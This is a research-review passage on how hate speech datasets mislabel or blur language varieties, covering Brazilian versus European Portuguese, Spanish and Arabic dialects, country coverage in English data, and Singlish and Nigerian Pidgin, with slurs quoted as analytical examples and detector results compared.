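Wang and colleagues list five datasets, from three papers, as Brazilian Portuguese and two as just "Portuguese". They say researchers distinguish the Brazilian and European varieties, but their table has no row for European Portuguese. Much of the data in one of the two "Portuguese" datasets, a 2019 collection of tweets, is probably not from Portugal, though the label could easily lead a reader to think it is.

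Tonneau and colleagues put all their Portuguese datasets under one language, so their grouping doesn't show how much of the data is Brazilian. Three of the five datasets they kept, ToLD-Br, HateBR and TuPy-E, come from Brazil. By the sizes they give, these contain 37,185 of the 46,914 labelled posts, or 79%. The other two are the 2019 tweets and the Portuguese part of *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of artificial test messages in ten languages. The true Brazilian share could be different, since they could not obtain three other Portuguese datasets. Their analysis of which countries tweets came from covered only English, Arabic and Spanish.

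People who reuse the datasets can also omit the distinction between Brazilian and European Portuguese. *CultureLLM* (2024), a project on cultural differences in language models, describes three hate speech and offensive language datasets under the heading "Portuguese". All three are Brazilian, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can detect hate speech from Portugal.

Language models may add to the problem by producing Brazilian text when asked for "Portuguese" examples. Sousa, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Portuguese Variety Identification with Cross-Domain Approaches*, report that Brazilian text predominates online and biases models towards that variety. This matters for synthetic datasets such as *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), whose title specifies only "Portuguese". Sousa and colleagues built a tool that tells the two varieties apart, which dataset makers could use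 to sort collections not labelled by country.

### The main datasets

Most of the Brazilian datasets come from Twitter, Instagram or news comments, and Brazilians labelled at least three of them:

| Dataset | Messages | Selection | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffComBR (2017) | 1,250 comments on the Globo news site | Random comments on politics and sports news | Three per comment |
| ToLD-Br (2020) | 20,818 tweets | Keywords, hashtags and certain users | Brazilian university students, three per tweet |
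| HateBR (2021) | 7,000 Instagram comments | Popular posts by six Brazilian politicians | Highly educated Brazilians, three per comment |
| TuPy-E (2023) | 9,367 tweets | Hate-related keywords and random sampling | Highly educated Brazilians, three per tweet |

A fifth dataset, OLID-BR, covers offensive language in general. Wang and colleagues list Twitter, YouTube and existing datasets as its sources, but found no clear account of how many people labelled each message.

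*HateBR* shows how selection shapes a dataset. Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) collected 500 comments from each of 30 posts published in the second half of 2019, then removed more than half of the comments, partly to discard those with no real text and partly to leave equal numbers of offensive and harmless ones. The annotators, all women with a PhD or studying for one, came from the north and southeast of Brazil. People elsewhere in the country may use some insults differently, so even the label "Brazilian Portuguese" leaves out useful information.

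Only 727 of the 7,000 comments in HateBR count as hate speech. *Contextual-Lexicon Approach for Abusive Language Detection* (Vargas, Góes et al., 2021) breaks these down by target. Hostility towards supporters of a political party accounts for 496 (68%), while 17 are homophobic, eight are racist and one is xenophobic. A detector trained on HateBR would therefore have many examples of hostility over Brazilian party politics and very few of racism.

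### Who wrote the 2019 "Portuguese" tweets

In *A Hierarchically-Labeled Portuguese Hate Speech Dataset*, Fortuna, Rocha da Silva and colleagues (2019) describe the most widely reused dataset without a country in its label. They searched Twitter in March 2017 using 29 user profiles, 19 keywords and ten hashtags. From 42,930 messages, they kept those that Twitter had tagged as Portuguese, removed duplicates and very short messages, and took at most 200 tweets per search. This left 5,668 tweets from 1,156 users.

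None of these steps selected tweets by country, and the paper does not give the writers' nationalities. Its search words include *fufas*, a slang word for lesbians in Portugal, and *sapatão*, a Brazilian one, so the tweets are probably a mixture of European and Brazilian Portuguese. Later researchers classify the dataset differently. Vargas and colleagues describe it as European and Brazilian, while Ramos (2024), in *Automatic Hate Speech Detection in Portuguese Social Media*, counts it as European.

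Fortuna and colleagues describe their 18 annotators as "Portuguese native speakers", which could mean people from Portugal or native speakers of the language. The annotators were student volunteers, and three of them labelled each tweet. Their agreement score was only 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fortuna and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the annotators' lack of expertise. Unfamiliar Brazilian or European Portuguese slang could also be a cause, but they do not test this.

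Fortuna's public record of the collection, *Hate speech dataset annotated for Portuguese* (2017), leaves out the text of the tweets because of Twitter's terms, so it is harder to check the tweets by reading them.

### Collections from Portugal

Ramos's thesis, written at Iscte, a university in Lisbon, uses two collections from a project on hate speech in Portugal. One has 23,912 YouTube comments for training and 825 for testing, and the other has 21,546 tweets for training and 805 for testing. Both focus on four groups: Roma, migrants, people of African descent and LGBTQ+ people. The annotators were researchers with backgrounds in language sciences and social psychology.

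To collect the tweets, the team searched for 259 keywords and kept the results in Portuguese. Most were Brazilian, so the team added a second filter to keep only tweets posted in Portugal. This is a strong reason to doubt that any collection filtered only by language, including the 2019 one, represents Portugal.

The YouTube comments come from 88 videos, which the team found by starting with videos that had attracted hate speech and following YouTube's recommendations. This method does not guarantee that the commenters live in Portugal, and one comment in the thesis ends with "Greetings from Brazil". Location filters are also imperfect, since a Brazilian living in Lisbon may still write Brazilian Portuguese.

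### Words that change meaning

Some everyday words in Portugal are insults in Brazil. *Rapariga* is an ordinary word for a girl in Portugal, but in parts of Brazil it means a prostitute. *Bicha* can mean a queue in Portugal, while in Brazil it is best known as a slur for a gay man (a sense people in Portugal also know). The reverse is true of *paneleiro*, which literally means someone who makes or sells pots. In Portugal it is a slur for a gay man, and it appears in one of the hateful tweets Ramos quotes.

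Suppose a detector is trained only on Brazilian messages. If *rapariga* and *bicha* appear mostly in messages that annotators labelled hateful, the detector learns to score any message containing them higher. Someone in Portugal then writes "A rapariga está na bicha" ("The girl is in the queue"). Both nouns raise the score, and such a short sentence has little else to lower it, so the detector may flag a harmless message, a false positive that reduces precision.

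A tweet from Portugal that calls someone a *paneleiro* causes the opposite problem. The detector has seen few or no hateful examples of the word, so it may miss the insult, which reduces recall. It would have similar trouble with *zucas*, an insulting name for Brazilians that also appears in Ramos's examples. Brazilian datasets are unlikely to contain much hostility towards Brazilian migrants.

Context can prevent some of these errors. One YouTube comment in the thesis uses *panasca*, another slur for a gay man, and adds that being one means "to stop being human". A Brazilian detector might catch that comment without knowing the slur. A longer message about a supermarket queue would also give the detector more evidence that *bicha* was harmless, if its underlying language model had been trained on enough text from Portugal.

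Like *aboki* in the Hausa tweets, *bicha* would also be a poor search keyword, since in Portugal it could return complaints about waiting times.

### What the Portuguese experiment shows

Ramos compared several language models on the two collections from Portugal. The most useful comparison is between three versions of BERTimbau, a model that learned from Brazilian web text:

- **BERTimbau** had no further training before Ramos used it.
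- **BERTimbau-hatebr** had also trained on the labelled comments in HateBR.
- **HateBERTimbau** had also trained on 229,103 unlabelled tweets in European Portuguese, taken from offensive conversations.

Ramos then trained all three on labelled messages from Portugal, first using one collection at a time and then using both together. The F1 scores for the hateful class were:

| Model | YouTube test, YouTube training | YouTube test, both | Twitter test, Twitter training | Twitter test, both |
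|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTimbau | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.429 | 0.469 |
| BERTimbau-hatebr | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.438 | 0.486 |
| HateBERTimbau | 0.871 | 0.860 | 0.473 | 0.456 |

Ramos concludes that a model retrained on European Portuguese works better than one trained only on Brazilian text. The results give this limited support. HateBERTimbau, the retrained model, did best when the training and test messages came from the same platform, but its lead over BERTimbau was statistically significant only on YouTube. When the training data included both collections, the lead shrank to 0.002 on YouTube and disappeared on Twitter, where a third model, trained on Brazilian hate speech, did best.

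Even HateBERTimbau's lead on YouTube may not come from training on European Portuguese. Its extra training text was from Portugal, but it was also from Twitter and from offensive conversations, and any of these could have helped. To find out which, a researcher could retrain BERTimbau on the same number of Brazilian tweets from offensive conversations and compare the result with HateBERTimbau.

The high scores on YouTube are also largely due to the share of hate in the test data, about 72%, compared with 21% on Twitter. Flagging every message as hate would score 0.84 on YouTube and 0.34 on Twitter. HateBERTimbau beats those scores by 0.03 on YouTube and 0.13 on Twitter, even though its Twitter score is much lower than its YouTube score.

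Every version of BERTimbau had trained on labelled messages from Portugal before the test, so these results don't measure zero-shot transfer from Brazil to Portugal. Ramos also tried general-purpose chatbots without training them on either collection. GPT-3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced, scored 0.502 on the tweets, above all three versions of BERTimbau. But a chatbot's training text isn't limited to one variety of Portuguese, so its score doesn't measure how well Brazilian data transfers.

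A direct test would be to train one detector on Brazilian messages and another on messages from Portugal, then try each on both. Researchers have run such experiments on varieties of Spanish. *When Does Hate Transfer?*, which tests transfer between 14 languages, does not include Portuguese.

### Separating variety from topic, platform and labels

Simply running a HateBR detector on the tweets from Portugal would not settle the question. A low score could have at least four causes besides the variety:

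- **Topic.** Racism, homophobia and xenophobia account for only 26 of HateBR's 727 hateful comments, while the tweets from Portugal were chosen for exactly these kinds of hate.
- **Platform.** Comments under a politician's Instagram post differ from tweets in length and style.
- **Labels.** HateBR counts a comment as offensive if it contains any pejorative term, so a detector trained on its offensive labels would learn a broader class than hate speech.
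- **Share of hate.** Half of HateBR is offensive and 10% is hate speech, compared with 21% hate speech in the Twitter test from Portugal.

Differences like these can greatly affect scores even within one variety. Ramos's two collections come from the same project and cover the same four groups, but HateBERTimbau scored 0.871 on one and 0.473 on the other. Much of that gap comes from the different shares of hate in the two test sets. The labels probably contributed too, as agreement between annotators was 0.546 for the YouTube comments and 0.355 for the tweets.

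A fairer experiment would use the same platform, topics, annotation guidelines and proportion of hateful messages in both countries. Researchers could also rewrite each test message in the other variety without changing its topic or label. Any drop in F1 would then come mainly from the wording.

Ramos argues that Brazilian models are unsuitable for Portugal because hate speech depends on a country's history and on which communities people attack there. This would be a good reason to collect data locally even if the two countries used identical words. But the thesis does not measure how much language and setting each contribute to the problem.

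### African varieties

Portuguese is also an official language in Angola, Mozambique and several other African countries, but neither survey identifies a hate speech dataset from any of them. Ramos's collections include hate against people of African descent, but covering these targets is different from covering the Portuguese written in Angola or Mozambique.

The 2019 tweets may include some by African writers, since the makers did not filter by country, but no label would identify them. Sousa and colleagues' tool could not find them either, because it distinguishes only between European and Brazilian Portuguese.

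## Countries and dialects within English, Spanish and Arabic

English, Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in roughly twenty or more countries, but much of their hate speech data comes from only a few. Tonneau and colleagues traced tweets in hate speech datasets to their writers' countries and found mostly Americans and Britons in the English datasets, Chileans and Spaniards in the Spanish ones, and Jordanians in the Arabic ones. Slurs, targets and judgements of what is hateful differ between countries. It is harder to tell how much this harms detection because, as with Portuguese, datasets from different countries also tend to differ in topic and labelling.

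### Tracing tweets to countries

Public datasets usually leave out the writers' locations for privacy reasons, so Tonneau and colleagues had to recover them. They first collected tweet IDs from public files or from the datasets' makers, and obtained them for nine of the 15 English datasets that used Twitter, six of the 11 Arabic ones and four of the six Spanish ones.

They then used Twitter's data service to look up the coordinates attached to each tweet (its geotag) and the location typed into the writer's profile. If a writer had a geotagged tweet, the researchers used the country of the geotag. Only 1–2% of tweets have a geotag, so for the other writers they ran the profile location through a Google service that converts place names into countries. In a manual check of 50 placed locations per language, 92–96% were correct. The service could not place some usable locations, such as flag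 emojis or "Down Under" for Australia.

| | English | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with IDs | 155,974 | 456,892 | 24,752 |
| Tweets placed in a country | 50,116 | 247,408 | 13,273 |
| Placed tweets as a share of all labelled posts | 8% | 52% | 27% |

Finally, they compared each country's share of the writers with its share of three larger groups: people who posted on Twitter on one day in September 2022, users of Facebook and Instagram, and all speakers of the language. Richer countries were generally overrepresented among the writers, and poorer ones underrepresented. The underrepresented countries included India, Nigeria and Pakistan in English; Colombia, Venezuela and Peru in Spanish; and Egypt, Algeria and Iraq in Arabic.

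The mix of countries in the English datasets partly reflects who uses Twitter. The countries with the most writers in these datasets also have the most English-speaking Twitter users, and the correlation between the two sets of shares is 0.99. One very large country can produce a correlation that high almost alone, however, and Tonneau and colleagues still found large gaps between the datasets and Twitter as a whole. The correlation is much weaker for Spanish (0.43) and Arabic (0.21), where dataset makers often deliberately chose a country. Jordan's lead in Arabic comes largely from a single very large dataset, and Chile's lead in Spanish from one whose makers searched for Chilean words.

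The English result has the weakest support because it describes only 8% of the labelled posts. Those posts are not a random sample, since deleted tweets are missing, users in some countries may be more willing to state their location, and whole datasets are absent, including 24,802 tweets that Thomas Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. Still, it would take a very unusual set of missing tweets to make India or Nigeria a major source of English data. The Spanish shares also depend on which tweets the team could recover. The four Spanish datasets contain 34,516 tweets, almost 10,000 more than the number of IDs.

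English datasets also include the least information about who labelled them. Excluding synthetic datasets, 66% of the Spanish datasets and 63% of the Arabic ones record where both the messages and the annotators came from, and the two origins at least partly match. No English dataset records both. Most list only a platform, such as Twitter, and a crowdsourcing site. This makes labelling mistakes hard to spot. For example, "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in the UK, so an annotator's country could determine the label.

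### Selecting a variety by location

Dataset makers can also use location from the start to collect messages from one country. Arango, Pérez and colleagues did this for Chile in *Multilingual Resources for Offensive Language Detection* (2022). They asked seven Chilean students for search terms and got 132. Some were insults, others neutral words for groups that people argue about, such as *haitianos* ("Haitians"). A Twitter search for these terms, limited to Spanish tweets from the Chile area, returned about 61,000 tweets. The team took a sixth of the results for each term, and the final dataset has 9,834 tweets.

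Three Chileans practised labelling the same tweets until they agreed more than 90% of the time, then each labelled a separate portion. The resulting dataset includes hostility that one from Spain would probably lack, such as abuse of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina. It also includes local insults such as *flaite*, a contemptuous word for poor or uneducated people.

Local search terms can also select a variety, though they bring in some unrelated messages. Vásquez, Andersen and colleagues (2023) collected 11,000 tweets containing nouns that refer to LGBTQ+ people for *HOMO-MEX*, a dataset on hatred of this community in Mexico. The list in its repository includes slurs and their diminutives, but also usually harmless words such as *tortilla* and *transformer*. This is probably one reason why the annotators had a separate label for irrelevant tweets. Eleven of the 12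 annotators were Mexican and one was Colombian.

Most work of this kind concerns text, but *MexHat* (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante, 2026) labels about 1,000 video clips in Mexican Spanish as hate speech, offensive or neither.

A writer's location does not determine which variety they write, just as Brazilians in Lisbon may still write Brazilian Portuguese. Even when the writer's background is known, the message may contain no features of a local variety.

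### Sentences that belong to several varieties

*Common Ground, Diverse Roots* (Lopetegui, Riabi and Seddah, 2024) shows that many Spanish sentences cannot easily be traced to one country. It describes an older collection of sentences from newspapers in Spain and Argentina, each labelled with the newspaper's country. Annotators identified the country correctly only 54.9% of the time, little better than chance. A later version of the collection added a label for sentences that could come from either country or showed no sign of either, and 38% of the Spanish sentences received it.

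Lopetegui and colleagues found even more overlap on social media. Three Cubans labelled 1,762 tweets from two days in July 2021, during large protests in Cuba. They could not tell whether a tweet was Cuban in 46% of cases. Other readers might have noticed clues that these three missed, so the figure depends on the annotators as well as the tweets.

A single variety label is misleading for many messages. A tweet posted in Havana may be worded just as someone in Lima or Seville would write it. If a dataset maker labels it "Cuban Spanish", a model trained on that label to identify varieties will treat ordinary Spanish as a sign of Cuban Spanish. Labelling the whole dataset "tweets from Cuba" would be accurate, because it makes no claim about the wording of each tweet.

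Researchers can find many of these sentences without rereading everything. Lopetegui and colleagues trained a model to choose between two varieties and recorded its confidence in its choice on each pass through the data. They sorted the sentences from lowest to highest confidence. Of the first 500 newspaper sentences, 63% were common to both varieties, compared with 39% when the order was random. For the tweets, the figures were 66% and 46%. The method is too inaccurate for relabelling sentences automatically, but it is useful for deciding which ones a person should check.

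### How well Spanish detectors transfer

Dataset names are no clearer in Spanish than in Portuguese. Wang and colleagues list Mexican Spanish separately from "Spanish", explaining that researchers distinguish it from European Spanish. But none of the three datasets they list as "Spanish" is known to come only from Spain. Arango and colleagues found no stated origin for two of them, from 2018 and 2019. The third, by Galo Castillo-López, Arij Riabi and Djamé Seddah, covers both Spain and Latin America.

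Castillo-López and colleagues built a dataset of 4,000 tweets in 2023 to study transfer between varieties of Spanish. The tweets were selected by location and keyword and labelled for xenophobia. Tonneau and colleagues cite the work as evidence that detectors perform unequally across dialects of one language, and take from it the example of *fregar*, which can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador. All three annotators were Latin American, which is a weakness because they may have mislabelled tweets from Spain if they were unfamiliar with usage there. If a detector did worse on those tweets, the labels could be partly responsible.

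Arango and colleagues tested transfer between their Chilean tweets and a dataset with Spanish and English parts from a 2019 contest on detecting hatred of women and immigrants. The table gives the results for the best of three models. The first number is F1, and the second measures how well the model ranks offensive messages above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Tested on Chilean tweets | Tested on the 2019 Spanish tweets |
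|---|---|---|
| 2019 English tweets | 0.488 and 0.609 | 0.646 and 0.731 |
| 2019 Spanish tweets | 0.467 and 0.530 | not tested |
| Chilean tweets | not tested | 0.567 and 0.642 |

Detectors trained on one of the two Spanish datasets did poorly on the other, particularly when tested on the Chilean tweets, which they ranked barely better than chance. Arango and colleagues attribute this to differences between the varieties of Spanish and between the groups that people attack in each place, but say the question needs more study.

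The English results give reason to doubt that differences between varieties of Spanish were the main problem. A detector trained on English did better on the 2019 Spanish tweets than one trained on Chilean Spanish, and English training data also did slightly better than Spanish on the Chilean tweets. The 2019 English and Spanish tweets came from the same contest, so they shared topics and labelling rules. In this experiment, those similarities seem to have mattered more than sharing a language. The origin of the 2019 Spanish tweets is also uncertain. Arango and colleagues say in one place that the tweets come from Spain, but in another that the dataset's creators specified no location and that the few geotags include both Spain and Mexico. The test therefore compares Chilean Spanish with a mixture rather than a known second variety.

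### Regional words in Argentina and Uruguay

Local words can help or mislead a hate speech detector. *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (Pérez, Miguel and Cotik, 2024) studies the variety of Argentina and Uruguay, which more than a tenth of native Spanish speakers use. Some Rioplatense insults are ordinary words elsewhere. For instance, *trola* means a lie in Spain but is a slur for a woman in Rioplatense Spanish.

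The study compared three large language models with BETO, a smaller Spanish model, on 5,670 Twitter replies to Argentine news outlets. Of these, 479 were hateful towards women, LGBTQ+ people, ethnic groups or immigrants, or poor people. BETO was first trained on about five million unlabelled Rioplatense tweets and then on 36,420 labelled ones. The large models were given only 12 worked examples and instructions that named the variety of Spanish and the country.

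| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETO, trained on local data | 0.729 | 0.563 | 0.635 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.392 | 0.612 | 0.478 |
| Mixtral | 0.251 | 0.838 | 0.386 |
| Aya | 0.119 | 0.930 | 0.212 |

The large models caught more of the hateful replies but also flagged many harmless ones. GPT-3.5 did beat BETO on hatred of LGBTQ+ people (0.499 against 0.457), which is often ironic and contains no slur. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the gap is weak evidence of how a current model would handle Rioplatense Spanish.

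All the models that Pérez and colleagues examined did better on replies containing regional words. BETO's average F1 was 0.60 with these words and 0.48 without, and GPT-3.5's was 0.50 and 0.37. Many of the words are insults, such as *planero*, a contemptuous name for someone on welfare, so they make hate easier to spot. Replies with regional words were also more often hateful (16%, compared with about 9% overall), and F1 tends to rise with the share of hate. The result does not mean that detectors cope well with regional Spanish in general. The list of regional words came from a crowdsourced dictionary and was incomplete, and the study had no second variety for comparison.

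The study also trained the models on unlabelled local tweets, which raised BETO's average F1 from 0.570 to 0.614 and that of RoBERTuito, a model built for Spanish social media, from 0.582 to 0.598. BETO had previously been trained on sources such as Wikipedia, so some of its larger gain may come from adapting to tweets in general rather than to Rioplatense Spanish.

### Arabic

Arabic speakers write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic, but in conversation, and often on social media, they use their regional variety. These varieties can differ so much that a Moroccan and a Syrian may not understand each other, so dataset makers have a practical reason to choose local annotators. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this may be why Arabic datasets record their annotators' origins more often than English ones.

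Several Arabic datasets name a variety and match the annotators to it:

| Dataset | Variety | Messages | Selection | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-HSAB (2019) | Levantine | 5,846 tweets | Hate-related keywords | Three Levantine speakers |
| T-HSAB (2019) | Tunisian | 6,039 posts | Hate-related keywords | Three Tunisians |
| Let-Mi (2021) | Levantine | 6,550 tweets | Replies to female journalists in Lebanon | Three Levantine speakers |
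| Jordanian dataset (2023) | Jordanian | 403,688 tweets | Keywords and users in Jordan's main cities | Native Jordanian speakers |

Levantine Arabic is the group of varieties spoken in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. L-HSAB and Let-Mi both contain Levantine tweets, but their labels differ. Annotators for L-HSAB labelled each tweet as normal, abusive or hateful. A hateful tweet had to direct abusive language at a person or group and demean them because of their identity. Let-Mi covers only misogyny, and its annotators labelled each tweet as not misogynistic or as one of seven kinds of misogyny, such as threats of violence, sexual harassment or attempts to discredit a woman. All three annotators agreed on 5,529 of the tweets, and two of the three agreed on the other 1,021.

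A tweet that attacks a religious group could be labeled hateful under L-HSAB's rules and non-misogynistic under Let-Mi's. To combine the two into one larger Levantine dataset, researchers have to relabel some of the messages or limit the task to misogyny.

If Jordanian Arabic is classed as Levantine, as it usually is, the Jordanian dataset and the two smaller Levantine ones make up about 87% of the labelled Arabic posts that Tonneau and colleagues collected. Their list has no dataset specifically for Egypt, the most populous Arabic-speaking country. A 2021 collection of 9,833 tweets on misogyny does include Egyptian Arabic, along with Gulf, Levantine and Modern Standard Arabic. The Levantine part of that collection is the Let-Mi dataset under another name, so a researcher who trains a detector on one and tests it on the other may be using tweets from its training data.

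Surveys classify these datasets differently. Tonneau and colleagues label them all as Arabic, while Wang and colleagues count Levantine as a separate language and list the 2021 misogyny tweets as a mixture of Arabic and Levantine.

As in Spanish, many Arabic sentences belong to more than one variety. Lopetegui and colleagues cite work by Amr Keleg and Walid Magdy on software that assigns each Arabic sentence to a single dialect. Most of its apparent false positives were not errors, because the sentences were also valid in the dialect the software chose.

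### The same English posts in five countries

Spelling and vocabulary often vary less between countries in English than in Arabic, but annotators from different countries can still disagree about what counts as hate. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label the same 1,580 posts. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American dataset. They collected the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 for each country except the United States, using keywords suggested by local people. Five annotators in each country judged every post, and the majority vote became that country's label.

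The majority label was the same in all five countries for 56.2% of the posts, and in four of the five for another 25.5%. Labels from Australia and the UK matched most often, on 83.7% of posts, and those from Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. One post complained that Malays in Singapore acted "holier than thou". Most Australian and British annotators labelled it hate speech, but most Singaporean annotators did not.

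Some of this disagreement would occur in any group of annotators. To estimate how much, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five labels from the 25 on each post, ignoring country, and compared their majority votes. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts on average, compared with 78.8% for pairs of countries.

The difference is too large to be chance, but it is only about two percentage points. Most of the disagreement between two countries would also appear between any two small groups of people. Country matters more for some pairs. For example, agreement between Singapore and South Africa was seven points below the random average. Recruitment could explain part of that gap, because the Singaporeans came from a different crowdsourcing site. Two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts and found that the most common likely reason for disagreement was sarcasm,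 followed by personal views on divisive topics.

Detectors can match one country's judgements better than another's. A 2023 version of GPT-4 agreed with the American labels on 80.6% of posts and with the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. The gap remained on posts where all five annotators within a country had agreed (95% against 87%), so noisier labels from Singapore cannot fully explain it. When asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", GPT-4 agreed with the Singaporean labels slightly less often (73.3%). Lee and colleagues suggest that background information about the country might work better than its name alone. Newer models may respond differently.

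### African American English

Dialects also vary within a country. Many Black Americans speak African American English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary. In 2019, Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained detectors on five Twitter datasets and found that the detectors flagged tweets in African American English as abusive more often than tweets in standard American English. The same year, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call such tweets offensive when made aware of the dialect. This suggests that some of the bias came from annotators who misread the dialect, and that detectors learned it from their labels.

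Both findings concern the datasets and detectors of the time, so they don't show how often a 2026 model makes the same mistake. A model trained or graded on those datasets could still be affected by their labels. Tonneau and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond the United States, because people in poorer countries, who are poorly represented in the datasets, may also get worse protection from hate speech and have more of their harmless posts removed.

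### One broad dataset or many local ones

Collecting data separately for each country yields few examples of hate speech per dataset, because hate speech is rare. Only 633 of the 9,834 Chilean tweets are hate speech, and these are divided among several targets, including women, migrants and Indigenous people. A broad Spanish dataset could pool examples from many countries, and much of what a detector learned from it would apply in all of them, since a large share of sentences fit several varieties. The Chilean experiment also suggests that consistent topics and labels can matter more than a shared variety, and consistency is easier to achieve in one project than across twenty separate national projects.

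The largest countries may dominate a broad dataset. A detector trained on thousands of Mexican insults and three uses of *flaite* would probably miss the Chilean insult. It could also learn the wrong meaning of a word like *trola* if most of its examples came from Spain. A pooled dataset includes local hate speech only if someone has collected it, as the Chilean team did with hate speech against the Mapuche.

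None of these studies compares the two approaches directly. As with Portuguese, a fair test would need matching topics and labels in every country. A researcher could then train one detector on 20,000 messages from five countries together and a separate one for each country on 4,000 messages, and score them all on each country separately. The broad detector would have the advantage of more data, as it would in practice. Training another detector on only 4,000 messages drawn from all five countries would show how much of any difference came from the amount of data and how much from its variety.

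Until someone runs such a test, the safest choice is a broad dataset that records where each message and annotator came from. Users can then pool the messages or separate them by country, and check whether a score that is good on average is bad for Peru or Nigeria. Most English datasets don't allow this check because their makers never recorded the countries.

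## Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and other English-based varieties

Wang and colleagues mention Singlish and Hinglish as regional and creole languages that hate speech datasets now cover, but add that "a strong English basis remains". Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin take most of their words from English, but detectors trained on American posts miss many insults in both languages and misread some harmless phrases. Datasets from Singapore and Nigeria improve detection considerably, though much of their text is ordinary English.

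### Creole, colloquial English or code-switching

Nigerian Pidgin fits the term "creole" best. It began as a contact language, many people now grow up speaking it, and its grammar differs from that of English. *Na* links a subject to a noun, as "is" does, *dey* marks an action in progress, and *don* marks a completed one. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) quotes the harmless tweet "She don already made up her mind sha", where *don* means "has". Misreading it as "don't" would reverse the meaning.

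Some linguists consider Singlish a creole because much of its grammar comes from Chinese varieties and Malay. Others consider it the informal end of Singapore English, since many speakers also use standard English and move gradually between the two. Hate speech papers also differ in how they describe it. *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) calls Singlish a colloquial form of English, while *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) and *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) call it a creole. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes it as code-mixed. Roy Ka-Wei Lee co-wrote three of these four papers, and each of the three describes Singlish differently.

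Linguists usually describe Hinglish as code-switching between Hindi and English, which its speakers also encounter separately, so it doesn't belong with Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin. Wang and colleagues treat Hinglish as a separate language in one dataset but classify six Hindi–English datasets as code-switched.

### What the label changes

A dataset maker who treats Singlish as English can have any English speaker label it and use any English dataset to help train the detector. One who treats it as a separate language needs Singaporean annotators and a way to filter out standard English. One who treats it as code-switching might tag each word with its language, but that doesn't work for words like *chionging* ("rushing"), which Foo and Khoo give as an example of a Chinese root with an English *-ing*.

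The Singlish label can also be applied to data that is not Singlish. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) has a table that lists two training datasets as "Singlish 1" and "Singlish 2". The first is HateXplain, a collection of American posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, and the second is Waseem and Hovy's 2016 collection of tweets. Ng and colleagues explain that English represents Singlish in their experiment, but someone compiling a catalogue from the table could record 28,211 English posts as Singlish.

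### How an English detector fails

Ilevbare, Alabi and colleagues (2024), in *EkoHate*, include the mild example "This guy na mumu honestly", which means "This guy is a fool, honestly". They label it abusive, not hateful. A detector splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores the whole from what it has learned about each token and its neighbours. If all its training examples were American, it would have this to work with:

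| Token | Meaning in Nigerian Pidgin | What American posts would have taught the detector |
|---|---|---|
| This guy | This man | Common and usually harmless |
| na | Is | Rare, and easily mistaken for a typing error or a form of "nah" |
| mumu | Fool | Rare, and closest to "muumuu", a loose dress |
| honestly | Honestly | Common and usually harmless |

Only *mumu* makes the sentence abusive, and the detector's training data probably contains no message with that word labelled as abuse. The other words are familiar and harmless, so the score is likely to be low. The detector would probably flag the sentence if "idiot" replaced *mumu*. In other sentences, the surrounding words can also signal abuse, as in "Stop spewing rubbish, mumu", an example from *NaijaHate* that is rude even without the Pidgin insult.

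Insults from other local languages cause the same problem. Tweets in *EkoHate* include the Yoruba insult *olodo* (roughly "dunce"), and Singlish has *siao* ("crazy"), from Hokkien. Singaporeans also coin words from English. *Yalam*, a word for Malays, is "Malay" spelled backwards. *Ceca*, a slur for Indian nationals, comes from the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India.

A message can have a local meaning even when all its words are familiar. Ilevbare and colleagues label "Just dey play oooo" as contempt for a politician, although it looks friendly. One of their detectors, trained on local tweets, correctly classified "Leave Lagos and return to Anambra omo werey" as abusive but failed to classify it as hateful. *Omo werey* is Yoruba for a mad person. The hateful part is in plain English, but a reader has to know that Anambra is a mainly Igbo state to see the message as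 an attack on someone's origins.

Detectors can also mistake harmless messages for hate speech. A detector trained on HateXplain gave very high scores to tweets containing a Hausa greeting, because one of its words is spelled like an American slur for Jews. When Foo and Khoo tested the language model Llama 2 on Singlish, it flagged a comment about carrying po chai pills, a stomach remedy, on trips. Its output described the pills as possible sexual enhancement drugs and *ya loh* ("yeah") as a mild profanity. But Llama 2 flagged nearly everything in that test, so a general tendency to over-flag may have contributed as much as unfamiliarity with Singlish.

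### SGHateCheck: a test in four languages

SGHateCheck adapts HateCheck, an English test made up of short artificial messages. Each group of messages tests one skill, such as telling hate speech apart from a message that quotes it to condemn it. Ng and colleagues produced versions in Singlish, Malay, Tamil and Mandarin. The Singlish version uses 601 templates, of which 371 are ChatGPT translations that bilingual translators checked, 77 are unchanged from HateCheck, and 153 are the translators' own. Filling the blanks with names of groups and common slurs gave 7,023 Singlish messages. Three annotators labelled each message in a sample, and Ng and colleagues dropped messages whose majority label differed from the intended one.

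They then tested five language models after training them on existing datasets. The table gives the averages for Singlish:

| Training data | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages left alone | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 27.7% | 95.2% | 0.404 |
| English, Mandarin and Malay | 45.5% | 84.2% | 0.507 |

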